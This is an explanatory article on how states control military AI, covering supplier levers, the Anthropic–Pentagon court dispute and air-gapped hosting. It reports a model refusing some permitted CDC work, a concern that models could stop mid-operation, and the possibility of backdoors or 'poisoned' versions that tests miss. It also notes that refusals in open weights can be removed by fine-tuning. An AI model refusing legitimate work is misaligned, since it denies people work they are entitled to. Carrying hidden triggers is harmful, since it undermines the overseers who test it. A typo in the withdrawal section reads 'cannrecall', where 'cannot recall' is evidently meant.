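# National Control of Military AI: Isolated Networks, Independent Audit, Retraining in Theatre and Human Authority

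## What a military AI system contains and what national control means

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to pick out vehicles in drone footage, to draft and summarise staff papers and, more recently, to operate other software. Private companies build most of the models used for this work, and for most countries those companies are foreign. National control of military AI is a state's ability to decide how such a model runs, who may examine and alter it, and what its outputs may trigger, even when the supplier (the company that trains or delivers the model) disagrees or withdraws. A model does nothing on its own, so national control also has to cover the rest of the system it runs in.

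### The parts of a system

A system starts with training data. For a model that recognises vehicles, this is typically thousands of images that people have labelled, for example as "truck", "tank" or "empty road". During training, the model guesses the label of each image. When it is wrong, an algorithm slightly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the model so that the correct label becomes more likely next time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these strengths weights, which is the standard term. In an image model, the first layers of connections come to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers combine these into objects. No programmer writes the rules for doing this, so nobody can work out how a model will behave by reading its weights the way an engineer reads source code.

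The weights are a file of numbers that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run the model, which is why much of the argument over control is about who has the weights.

Language models learn from text in a similar way, on a much larger scale. The first stage, pre-training, exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, which few defence ministries could justify. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a new and usually far smaller dataset, is much cheaper. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from the outputs of a stronger model. When a model is run, which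 engineers call "inference", it takes in a picture or a question and computes an output. This doesn't change its weights, so it will keep making the same kind of mistake until somebody retrains it.

All of this needs chips. A drone carries a small processor, while a language model for a headquarters may need a server with several large chips. Hosting means keeping those chips powered, cooled and connected. It can be done on the aircraft, in a headquarters, in a national data centre or in a company's cloud.

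The harness is the software around the model that sends it tasks, limits its tools, records its outputs and passes them on. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, content processing and web access to models such as GPT-5. Governments now buy harnesses separately. The UK Cabinet Office, in *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), announced a £3.1 million contract with Arondite for a project called Sovereign Harness, which should let the armed forces swap models from many suppliers without replacing the systems underneath.

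The users include the officers who read the outputs and the administrators who install updates and decide what the system logs. The output often goes to a person at a screen. It can also go to a weapon, which may then apply physical force (a kinetic effect), or to a computer network, whose settings then change (a digital effect).

### Three kinds of system

A recognition model takes in sensor data, usually images, and returns labels and positions. It can be small enough to run on the drone or sensor itself. *Trusted, Sovereign AI* (2026), a white paper from the French defence company Thales, describes AI running directly in aircraft pods, naval systems and ground units so that it keeps working when an enemy jams the radio link. A recognition model's typical weakness is drift, the loss of accuracy when conditions in the field move away from the training data, for example because of snow or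 a new kind of camouflage net.

A staff language model reads and writes text for people in a headquarters. The French Army has developed its own, called Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff, as Ruitenberg (2026) reported in *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise*. Models can also be part of a larger command system. France is building one, Arcadia, with Mistral AI, Safran.AI, Thales and Airbus, as an alternative to the Maven Smart System that the US company Palantir supplies to NATO. Arcadia will enter service no earlier than the end of 2027, according to Lausson (2026), in *« Je pense qu'il faut refuser de dépendre de solutions américaines »*. When a staff model invents a fact or leaves one out, an officer has a chance to notice before anyone acts on the text.

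An agent removes that chance unless its harness restores it. It is a model, usually a language model, with access to tools such as a browser, a memory or a command line. It plans a step, uses a tool, reads the result and plans the next step. An analysis from Fudan University of the US military's January 2026 AI strategy describes both uses of language models. One programme, GenAI.mil, gives staff across the department access to generative models, while another, Agent Network, is for campaign planning, battle management and decision support. For cyber defence, Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security*, call for explicit rules on when an AI system may only recommend blocking an internet address or isolating a network, and when it may do so itself.

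One company can supply the models for very different military systems. French forces use Mistral's models to draft arms contracts and plan naval missions, and also in a robotics unit called Pendragon, as Thierry (2026) reported in *« Un véritable changement de paradigme »*. A dispute with a single supplier could therefore affect both procurement and robotics.

### A buyer and five questions

A medium-sized state with a capable army and no large AI industry might want to buy two AI models. One is a recognition model that marks vehicles in video from its reconnaissance drones. A foreign defence company sells this model already installed. The other is a language model that brigade staffs can use to summarise reports and draft orders. For the language model, the state can choose either a closed model, whose weights the supplier keeps secret or delivers only under its own protection, or an open-weight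 model, whose weights others can download and run.

For each part of each system, the state can ask who can run, inspect, change, stop and replace it. The army can run the drone model and can stop it by grounding the drone. But if the weights arrive encrypted, the army cannot inspect or change them, and it may be unable to replace the model with another company's. The state has less control over running a closed staff model in the supplier's cloud, because the supplier can end access. With an open-weight model on its own servers, the state can run, inspect and change the weights, but it still depends on the chips and on people who know how to do the work.

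Some buyers already get most of this by contract. Palantir and the chip company NVIDIA offer US agencies open models for isolated systems. *Palantir & NVIDIA launch air-gapped AI for agencies* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the agencies can train the models on their own data and own the results, including the weights. But a state that owns the weights may still lack the infrastructure to run them. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that rules about data location or ownership are insufficient where power, cooling and networks limit what a system can do.

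*Sovereign AI* (2025) points out that a model that begins under national control can acquire foreign dependencies through updates, user feedback and links to outside services. A ministry would therefore have to ask the five questions again after every significant change.

### Competing definitions of sovereignty

Most of the literature discusses control as "sovereignty". *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of the debate, found that authors use "AI sovereignty" for several different projects and that the shared term can hide their differences. Three definitions aimed at defence show how much its meaning can vary.

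The narrowest comes from Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*. They define "decision sovereignty" as a state's authority over six elements of a decision that AI supports. The examples here apply each element to the medium-sized state:

- Policy: which outputs may inform which actions. A summary from the staff model may help to plan a supply route, for instance, but may not add a name to a target list.
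- Routing: which model receives which task, what takes over when it fails, and which outputs go to a human reviewer.
- Version: when to upgrade a model, when to hold it at a known version, and when to go back to an older one or substitute another.
- Constraint: what the model refuses to do, where its permitted uses end, and at what point a case goes to a higher authority.
- Audit: what the system logs, and whether investigators can later trace where an output came from.
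- Action: who gives final approval, above all when lethal or coercive effects may follow.

Wei and Shu argue that a human in the loop does not amount to control, because an officer may approve every step and still choose only among options that a supplier's rules have filtered. They conclude that a state can safely use foreign models as long as it owns the software layer that governs them. The argument is plausible but conceptual. Wei and Shu ran no experiment, and they withhold the internal methods of the design they recommend.

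Thales writes about national control as a seller. In its white paper *Reconciling exports and sovereignty in the context of AI-enabled systems*, Addad, Blanchette and colleagues write that defence buyers want autonomous control across four pillars: client autonomy, information confidentiality, AI trustworthiness and reliable performance. Reliable performance matters because a model that cannot tell a bus from a missile launcher is of little use, even if the state fully controls it. Information confidentiality is not among the six elements, and none of the four pillars names human approval of an action. The company's other white paper, *Trusted, Sovereign AI*, uses a different set of four pillars (trust, sovereignty, innovation and future readiness) and calls human oversight non-negotiable.

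Maathuis and Cools wrote for military cyber security, where AI systems come closest to acting as agents. They first reviewed the datasets behind such systems, narrowing 3,860 articles to 52, and then built a framework with four dimensions: context, autonomy, stakeholder involvement and risk mitigation. Its five layers run from national strategy through governance, data and AI models to operations and infrastructure. The Thales pillar uses "autonomy" to mean the client's autonomy, whereas Maathuis and Cools use it to cover both how much independence an AI system receives and the resilience of the infrastructure that supports it. The measurements they propose include how often and how quickly humans override the system, and what share of critical data and models has a verified origin.

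Set against the five questions, the three texts overlap more than their headings suggest.

| Question | Wei and Shu | Addad and colleagues | Maathuis and Cools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Fallbacks when a model is unavailable | Offline deployment on trusted infrastructure | Infrastructure that survives attack |
| Inspect | Logs and records of origin | Signed logs, regular tests against attacks | Audits, staged attacks, records of origin |
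| Change | Timing of upgrades, rollback, refusal rules | Retraining on data the state does not share | Secure training and update pipelines |
| Stop | Final approval of actions | Safe modes when the system breaches its limits | Live human override |
| Replace | Substitution of one model for another | Open file formats for models | National or vetted components |

The two accounts differ most in the row on change. For Wei and Shu, change means choosing among finished versions of a model, whereas for Addad and colleagues it means altering the weights with a country's own data. The medium-sized state could satisfy all six elements of decision sovereignty and still own a drone model that it cannot retrain to recognise a new vehicle. Alternatively, it could retrain the model every week but have no rule about who may fire based on the model's output.

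*The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) describes a civilian scheme that divides sovereignty into data, compute, models and norms, and treats each as a range from full domestic control to managed dependence on foreign providers. Labelling a military system simply "sovereign" or "not sovereign" would hide where it stands on each range.

### Data at home, suppliers at home

Data residency, the storage of data on national soil, is easily mistaken for national control. The Canadian government warns that data in a cloud may fall under foreign law wherever the servers are (Stark and Wilkie, 2026, *Sovereign 2.0*). If the medium-sized state keeps its staff reports in a data centre in its own capital, but a foreign company administers the machines and holds the encryption keys, the state has residency without control. A state can also have control without residency. Writing about Ukraine,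 Maathuis and Cools accept that a sovereign computing environment may include secure enclaves on allied or commercial infrastructure, under specific agreements. Stark and Wilkie ask instead who can administer, approve, document and recover a service, and whether any single provider or jurisdiction could dictate the outcome in a crisis.

The other is national ownership of the supplier. Anthropic is an American company, and in July 2025 it announced an agreement with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Wei and Shu cite press reports that by March 2026 the company and the Pentagon were in open dispute over Anthropic's limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon was treating the company as a supply-chain risk. Conversely, a state that downloads a foreign open-weight model and runs it on its own servers has a good deal of control without a national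 supplier, because the developer cannot recall the weights after releasing them.

### Four requirements

In practice, a state that wants this kind of control needs four things. The first is isolation, the ability to run the model behind an air gap, with no connection to the internet or other outside networks. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue for this in *Securing Intelligence* for language models at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The second is independent audit by people who answer to neither the supplier nor the unit that wants the model. The third is in-theatre retraining, so that deployed forces can correct a model, or have it corrected, with data they collect where they operate. The fourth is restricted authority, meaning firm limits on who may let an output act on a weapon or a network.

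These requirements differ in importance for the medium-sized state's two purchases. Drift makes retraining urgent for the drone model, while the staff model needs isolation most because it handles secrets every day. The state also cannot meet the requirements one at a time, because meeting one can affect another. An air gap that keeps out the supplier's engineers also keeps out their routine updates, which leaves the army to do more of the retraining. Every retraining produces weights that no auditor has examined, and someone then has to decide whether the permissions commanders gave the old version still hold for the new one.

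## What control a supplier keeps after delivery

A supplier can limit what an armed force does with a model long after handing it over. It can do this in five main ways, and an air gap works much better against some than others.

| Supplier's lever | What the supplier can do | What an air gap removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Forbid certain uses by contract | The supplier's view of how the customer uses the model | The contract, and any quarrel about it |
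| Live access | Read prompts, change settings, switch the model off | All remote access | Control by whoever runs the servers |
| Trained behaviour | Train the model to refuse or favour certain outputs | Nothing | Everything in the weights, including any back door |
| Next version | Change the replacement, or never deliver one | Automatic updates | The customer's need for newer models |
| Withdrawal | End access, support or the licence | Sudden remote cut-off | Loss of support and of later versions |

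The best public evidence on these means of control comes from a dispute between the US military and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models. Government lawyers had a strong incentive to show that the supplier could interfere with its product, so the court record is stronger evidence than sales material would be.

### The Anthropic dispute

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Since March 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts what went wrong in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued on 27 August 2026.

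In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on military use. On 9 January 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth made this demand general policy and instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

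On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Two formal designations followed, both dated 3 March and based on different statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief.

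The US government could threaten to compel supply only because Anthropic is an American company. A medium-sized state that buys from a foreign supplier cannot make that threat.

### The usage policy

The version of Anthropic's policy that applied to defence work was already looser than the commercial one. It permitted offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, for example. The California court found that the policy was a purely contractual limit. Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means or directly see how the department used the model. The department's platform partners, rather than the department itself, had agreed to the policy. A ministry that buys a model through a prime contractor may therefore inherit restrictions from a contract it did not negotiate.

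An air gap makes a usage policy harder to police, because the supplier learns of a breach only if somebody tells it. The obligation and the potential for mistrust both remain. An Anthropic executive once questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), a summary of the later appeal ruling, notes that press reports in the record linked this episode to the operation on 3 January that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The government identified nothing that Anthropic did to stop the use, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it. But Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, cited the episode as a reason to doubt that the software would keep working.

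Michael also said that, at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two prohibitions. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy. But if a commander had to make that call, a company employee would hold part of the final approval, which Wei and Shu call "action" and reserve for the state. No network design can prevent this, because the approval would be given by telephone, so the remedy has to be in the contract.

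### Live access to the running system

Michael set out the department's case in a four-page memorandum of 2 March. His main warning was that Anthropic could disable Claude, or alter its behaviour, "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". This would be the most dangerous form of control, because the supplier could choose when to use it.

The California court found nothing in the record to explain how Anthropic could do such a thing. Its technical findings on Claude in the department's systems were:

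- Anthropic's role in deployment is limited to providing the model to the department or to a prime contractor.
- Deployed models are static. They do not change on their own, and Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut them down.
- Anthropic cannot see the department's prompts. Claude Gov has a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but the company cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot block or change an answer.
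- Anthropic cannot update a Claude model as it would conventional software. It has to train a new model, which completely replaces the old one.
- The department and outside cloud providers test each new model before the department approves it for use.

Most of these facts come from declarations by Anthropic's own executives, which would normally call for caution, but the government did not rebut them. It had also begun auditing its existing Anthropic technology for malicious or unintended intrusions, and it never claimed to have found any. The government also changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. His next declaration, a week later, discussed only the risk in model updates, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true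 concern".

The findings apply to one supplier and one way of delivering a model. A supplier that runs the model in its own data centre, or keeps a connection open for remote maintenance, has live access, which an air gap would remove. But if a contractor runs the servers, its staff can still stop the model or read the logs, regardless of who trained it. For the medium-sized state's staff model, who administers the servers therefore matters as much as whether they are connected to an outside network.

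Michael's memorandum also used "drift" to mean that Claude might "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. Static weights rule that out, but they do not prevent drift in the usual sense. A drone model that nobody can tamper with will still miss a vehicle that entered service after the model was trained.

### Behaviour trained into the model

Refusals that a supplier trains into a model are part of its weights, so they remain when the model runs on an air-gapped network. Anthropic protects the commercial version of Claude partly by training it to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and partly by running separate safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene in real time. These safeguards are outside the weights, so a supplier can leave them out of a military delivery. Claude Gov has only the passive monitor.

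This can get in the way of legitimate work. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission. The California court saw no sign that anyone at the CDC thought the limits malicious or negligent, but the agency did need the supplier's help. If a brigade had the same problem with a closed model on an isolated network, it would have to describe the fault to the supplier without revealing secrets, wait for a new model and then bring it onto the network. With an open-weight model, the army's own engineers could try to remove the refusal by fine-tuning.

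Hidden behaviour is harder to deal with than an open refusal. Department of Justice lawyers told the California court that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department cannot evaluate them as it would physical hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). Lin responded by pointing to existing tests, in which evaluators give each model prompts that imitate real uses and compare its behaviour with model baselines and human responses. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests, and the government had offered no evidence that they would miss vulnerabilities introduced by the company.

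That ruling was about who had produced evidence. It does not establish that the tests would find a well-made back door, which stays inactive until its trigger appears. A tester who does not know the trigger may never type it. But the government's argument gives no reason to single out one supplier. The government conceded that Anthropic's technology is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so a department that replaced Claude with a competitor's model would have the same problem. A trained preference can also filter options in the way Wei and Shu warn about, even if the model has no connection to the supplier.

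### Control of the next version

By the summer, the department's remaining technical argument was about models that Anthropic had not yet delivered. The department's lawyers said Anthropic might "poison" a future version by training it to behave in some unwanted way, and that the department would then install that version itself.

The California court did not consider this an emergency, because the department decides when to deploy a new model and can keep the old one. Lin added that many defence software vendors could try to slip an unwanted function into an update, but nobody had given an articulable reason to think Anthropic would.

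The US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit, which heard the challenge to the other designation, gave much more weight to the next version of the model. Anthropic told the judges that it had no back door or remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny, the majority replied that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". A customer that is free to refuse an update may therefore still have to accept it to keep its system current.

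The government's own conduct partly supports this. In April, weeks after the designations, news reports cited in the California order indicated that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos, a new Anthropic model. White House officials were also discussing further collaboration on it with the company. Lin treated this as evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic was a saboteur. It also shows how much agencies want a better model, even when they have just been ordered to give up the old one.

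The longer a customer can do without the next version of a model, the less power that version gives the supplier. The medium-sized state could keep the same drone model for years if its engineers could retrain it for new vehicles. Its staff model would probably become outdated sooner, because general language models improve quickly and opposing headquarters would be using the newer ones. Open weights reduce the supplier's power but do not eliminate it, because the developer can still publish its next model under a stricter licence or not publish it.

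### Two rulings on the same supplier

On 25 September 2026 the D.C. Circuit upheld the department's exclusion of Claude by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the majority thought the department had enough evidence to doubt Claude's reliability in operations, given the model's built-in limits and the unresolved contract dispute. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Katsas on "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". On the facts found in California, Anthropic cannot cause such a shutdown from outside. The risk is technically plausible only if the model learned in training to refuse certain requests and does so at a bad moment.

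The judges had already discussed this unpredictability at the May hearing. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" and that Katsas worried a model might not work as the government wants. Neither remark depends on the supplier having bad intentions.

The two statutes differ on intent. The designation that Lin struck down rested on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, under which a supply-chain risk exists where an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, or "maliciously introduce unwanted function" into it. Lin read the section as covering covert acts and hacks, not a company that argues openly about contract terms. The designation that survived rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority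 read this law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function, and held that no bad motive is needed. On that reading, a supplier that trains a model to refuse certain tasks can be a risk even if its reasons are admirable.

The D.C. Circuit therefore said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition. Congress had also given the D.C. Circuit exclusive authority to review designations under the 2018 law, so Lin's decision did not bind it. Both rulings stand for now. The department may keep Claude out of its own information systems and the systems that contractors integrate with them. But it may not enforce Hegseth's order that military contractors cut all commercial ties with Anthropic, and Lin also blocked the government-wide ban.

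The courts applied different statutes, but they also reached different conclusions about the government's motive. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions on AI safety. The outcomes do not formally conflict, because the courts were reviewing different official acts. However, their explanations of why the same officials acted as they did in the same week are hard to reconcile.

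Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should take its meaning from the verbs listed with it, such as "sabotage", so that the law covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts, not "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. This objection is practical as well as legal for any state that wants several willing suppliers, because a ministry that punishes open refusals may end up with companies that keep quiet about what their models cannot safely do.

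On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The petition was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take it up. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

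Whatever the full court decides, the two rulings give compatible accounts of the engineering. The supplier's lasting technical influence lies in the weights it delivers and those it will deliver next. The judges disagree on whether that influence makes a supplier dangerous. Neither court had to decide whether a supplier *should* be able to restrain a state in this way.

### Withdrawal of service

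A supplier cannrecall weights from a customer's isolated servers, but it can stop answering questions, fixing faults and offering new versions. If the software checks a licence with an expiry date, it may also stop working on that date without any outside signal, so a buyer should find out whether it has such a check before moving it onto the isolated network.

In the Anthropic case the customer ended the relationship, and the withdrawal was still slow. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help move the department to another supplier. The department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, though several civilian agencies suspended or blocked access to Claude at once. The California court also heard from trade associations whose members would have to re-engineer products they had built on Claude. An orderly departure with a cooperative supplier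 can therefore take half a year, time that a state does not have if it loses a hosted service overnight.

A supplier can shut off a service it hosts, as Microsoft did in 2025. That August the *Guardian*, with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls in Microsoft's Azure cloud. On 25 September Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's Ministry of Defense. Smith said that Microsoft does not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians, and that its review had found evidence supporting parts of the *Guardian*'s account. Microsoft continued its cybersecurity work for Israel.

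Microsoft said that it had relied on its own business records during the review and had not looked at the ministry's content. Those records included information about the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Encryption would not have protected the ministry from this decision, because a host knows roughly what it is supplying, and to whom, even when it cannot read the customer's files. Anthropic had no comparable information about the use of Claude Gov.

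Ukraine's use of Starlink, the satellite internet service of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, is a related case, although it involves no AI model. Ukrainian forces depend heavily on the service, and in September 2022 Ukraine wanted to use it to guide sea drones against the Russian fleet near Crimea. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk originally said that Musk had ordered engineers to switch off coverage there. Musk replied that coverage had never been active in the area and that SpaceX had declined an emergency request to turn it on, because agreeing would have made the company complicit in a major act of war. Isaacson accepted the correction.

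SpaceX also restricted the service in other ways. In February 2023 its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said that the company had taken steps to limit Ukraine's use of Starlink to control drones, and that it had never meant the service to be a weapon. In July 2025 the journalist Joey Roulette and colleagues reported that Musk had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counter-offensive in autumn 2022, including in parts of the Kherson region. SpaceX called that report inaccurate. The refusal near Crimea is not disputed, and it shows that a supplier can shape an operation by leaving a service switched off in one place.

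Owning the servers may therefore not be enough for the medium-sized state. It could run its staff model on an isolated network in the capital and still lose access to it at a forward headquarters if the only link between the two were a satellite service that a foreign company controls.

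## Running a model on an isolated network

An air gap removes a supplier's live access to a model and most of the supplier's help. The army has to carry in every file, power and cool the hardware, and diagnose faults itself. Viggh and Tsagaratos favour isolation partly because of cases such as the leak of Samsung's proprietary source code through ChatGPT. The amount of work isolation creates depends largely on where the model runs.

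### Three kinds of isolated hosting

An accredited classified cloud is a set of data centres that a company or agency runs for many government users on a secret network. "Accredited" means a government body has checked its security and approved it for information up to a certain classification. A disconnected private cloud runs similar software on racks in the customer's building, for that customer alone. A field server is a single machine, small enough to travel with a headquarters.

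The United States publishes its rules for classified clouds. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes security requirements for US military systems, sorts cloud services into impact levels by how sensitive the information is and how much harm its loss would do. Levels 2 to 6 in the table follow DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a security requirements guide from January of that year. Knox Systems' *DoD Cloud Computing SRG* (2026), a vendor summary, mentions a December 2025 revision that still uses impact levels. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls Level 7 a "semi-official term".

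| Impact level | Information | Usual connection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public, or unclassified and of low sensitivity | Internet |
| 4 | Unclassified, but protected by law or policy | NIPRNet, the military's unclassified network |
| 5 | As level 4 but needing more protection, plus unclassified national security systems | NIPRNet |
| 6 | Classified, up to Secret | SIPRNet, the Secret network |
| 7 | The most highly classified systems | Outside DISA's guide |

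At level 6, the supplier must keep the entire infrastructure separate from the one that serves its other customers, although DISA expects the separate version to be a close copy of the commercial product. DISA first assesses the cloud service and grants a provisional authorisation. An official in the organisation that wants to use the service then accepts the risk for that use. Both steps concern the security of the hosting, so a model in an approved cloud can still give poor answers.

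In May 2026 the War Department announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI at levels 6 and 7. It also reported that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil, but that platform is unclassified, so its popularity is weak evidence that models run well in isolation. Even a classified cloud is not completely isolated, because SIPRNet connects many military organisations and a contractor's staff may run the servers.

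A disconnected private cloud gives the army physical control. Google sells one, and surveys the site for space, power and cooling before a hardware company ships the racks. Closed models can also run on such a cloud. SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025) reported that Google had made its Gemini models generally available on air-gapped installations. Under DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the military owner of an on-premises cloud is responsible for securing all of it, from the hardware and network devices to the applications and login services.

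Google also makes a single air-gapped appliance for use as a field server. Microsoft and the company Armada offer a transportable data centre that can run AI while cut off from the public cloud. It falls between a field server and a private cloud.

The medium-sized state could host its staff model on a private cloud in the capital and put a copy on a field server in each brigade headquarters, so that a brigade could still use the model if its satellite link failed. The drone model already runs on the aircraft, but the army still needs a protected way to deliver new versions to it.

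### How much hardware the staff model needs

The memory that a model's weights occupy is roughly

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Developers often store each one in 16 or 32 bits, but engineers can round them to 8 or 4 bits, a process called quantisation. At 4 bits, 20 billion parameters need 20 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 10 billion bytes, or 10 GB, and one trillion parameters need about 500 GB. Sending 500 GB (4,000 billion bits) over a 100-megabit-per-second link takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, if nothing interrupts the transfer.

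| Example | Parameters | Bits each | Weights | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone recognition model | 50 million | 8 | 50 MB | 4 seconds |
| Smaller staff model | 20 billion | 4 | 10 GB | 13 minutes |
| The same, unrounded | 20 billion | 16 | 40 GB | 53 minutes |
| Large staff model | 1 trillion | 4 | 500 GB | 11 hours |
| The same, unrounded | 1 trillion | 16 | 2,000 GB | 44 hours |

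Rounding reduces accuracy, by much more in some models than in others. *On Accelerating Edge AI* (Sander, Dasari and colleagues, 2025) reproduces measurements for several image models shrunk to about a quarter of their size. Inception v3 fell only from 78.0% to 77.2% accuracy. MobileNet v2 fell from 71.9% to 63.7%, but recovered to 70.9% when its developers took the rounding into account during training. An army that buys a closed model usually can't repeat the training, so it should test the rounded version it will run.

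Besides its weights, a language model must hold in memory intermediate results for every token (a word or piece of a word) in each conversation. Suppose the smaller staff model has 48 layers, and each layer stores two lists of 1,024 numbers per token, at two bytes per number. That makes 48 × 2 × 1,024 × 2 bytes, or about 0.2 MB per token. Summarising reports that total 10,000 tokens then takes about 2 GB. If 20 officers request such summaries at once, the model needs about 40 GB for these results, four times as much as for its weights.

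The smaller model and its 20 users need about 50 GB and would fit on one chip with 80 GB of memory. The large model would need at least seven such chips for its weights alone. A server with eight would have 640 GB, leaving 140 GB for conversations and other software. If officers send more requests than the memory can hold, they have to wait or submit shorter documents. The memory needed therefore depends on how many people use the model at the busiest moment, for instance just before a commander's briefing, rather than on how many have an account.

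Power may limit the size of model a brigade can run. A server with one large chip might draw roughly 1.5 kilowatts, and a server with eight might draw 10. Over a day at full load, they would use 36 and 240 kilowatt-hours. A diesel generator that burns 0.3 litres per kilowatt-hour would need about 11 litres for the small server and 72 for the large one, not counting cooling. Someone has to deliver that fuel, and the heat and noise can help an enemy find the headquarters. The state might sensibly run a large model in the capital and a small one in the field.

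### Carrying the files across the gap

Engineers start on a connected computer that holds no secrets. They download the weights and everything needed to run them, including chip drivers, the program that loads the model, and the manuals. They record the exact version and its licence. The hosting software can take up as much space as a fairly large model. The files for Microsoft's disconnected cloud total more than 250 GB, according to the company's *Acquire disconnected operations for Azure Local*.

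Next, the engineers check that they have the right files. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the code. Comparing a file's hash with the published one reveals damage, but an attacker who replaces a file on a website can replace the published hash too. A digital signature is stronger evidence because only the holder of the supplier's secret key can make it, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Google accepts either SHA-256 or MD5 hashes for its air-gapped racks. SHA-256 is better because attackers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash.

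Google's *Update and patch device*, the manual for its field server, has the administrator check the signature after downloading the package, copy it to a USB drive, and check the signature again on a computer inside the air gap. The second check detects tampering in transit only if the army keeps a trusted copy of the public key inside the air gap. Otherwise, someone who altered the drive could also supply a false key.

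Scanning checks files for malicious software. Some older model formats, such as Python's "pickle", can run commands as soon as a computer opens the file, whereas the newer "safetensors" format holds only numbers and their labels. The army can refuse the older formats or convert them on a computer it is willing to lose. Scanning cannot detect a back door in the numbers themselves, so the audit has to check for one.

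The files then cross to the isolated network on a drive or through a cross-domain system. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2025) describes such a system as a way to connect networks with different security policies and levels of trust. The Australian Signals Directorate (2019) says its usual parts include content filters, malware scanners, "detonation chambers" (where software opens a suspicious file to see what it does), logs and data diodes.

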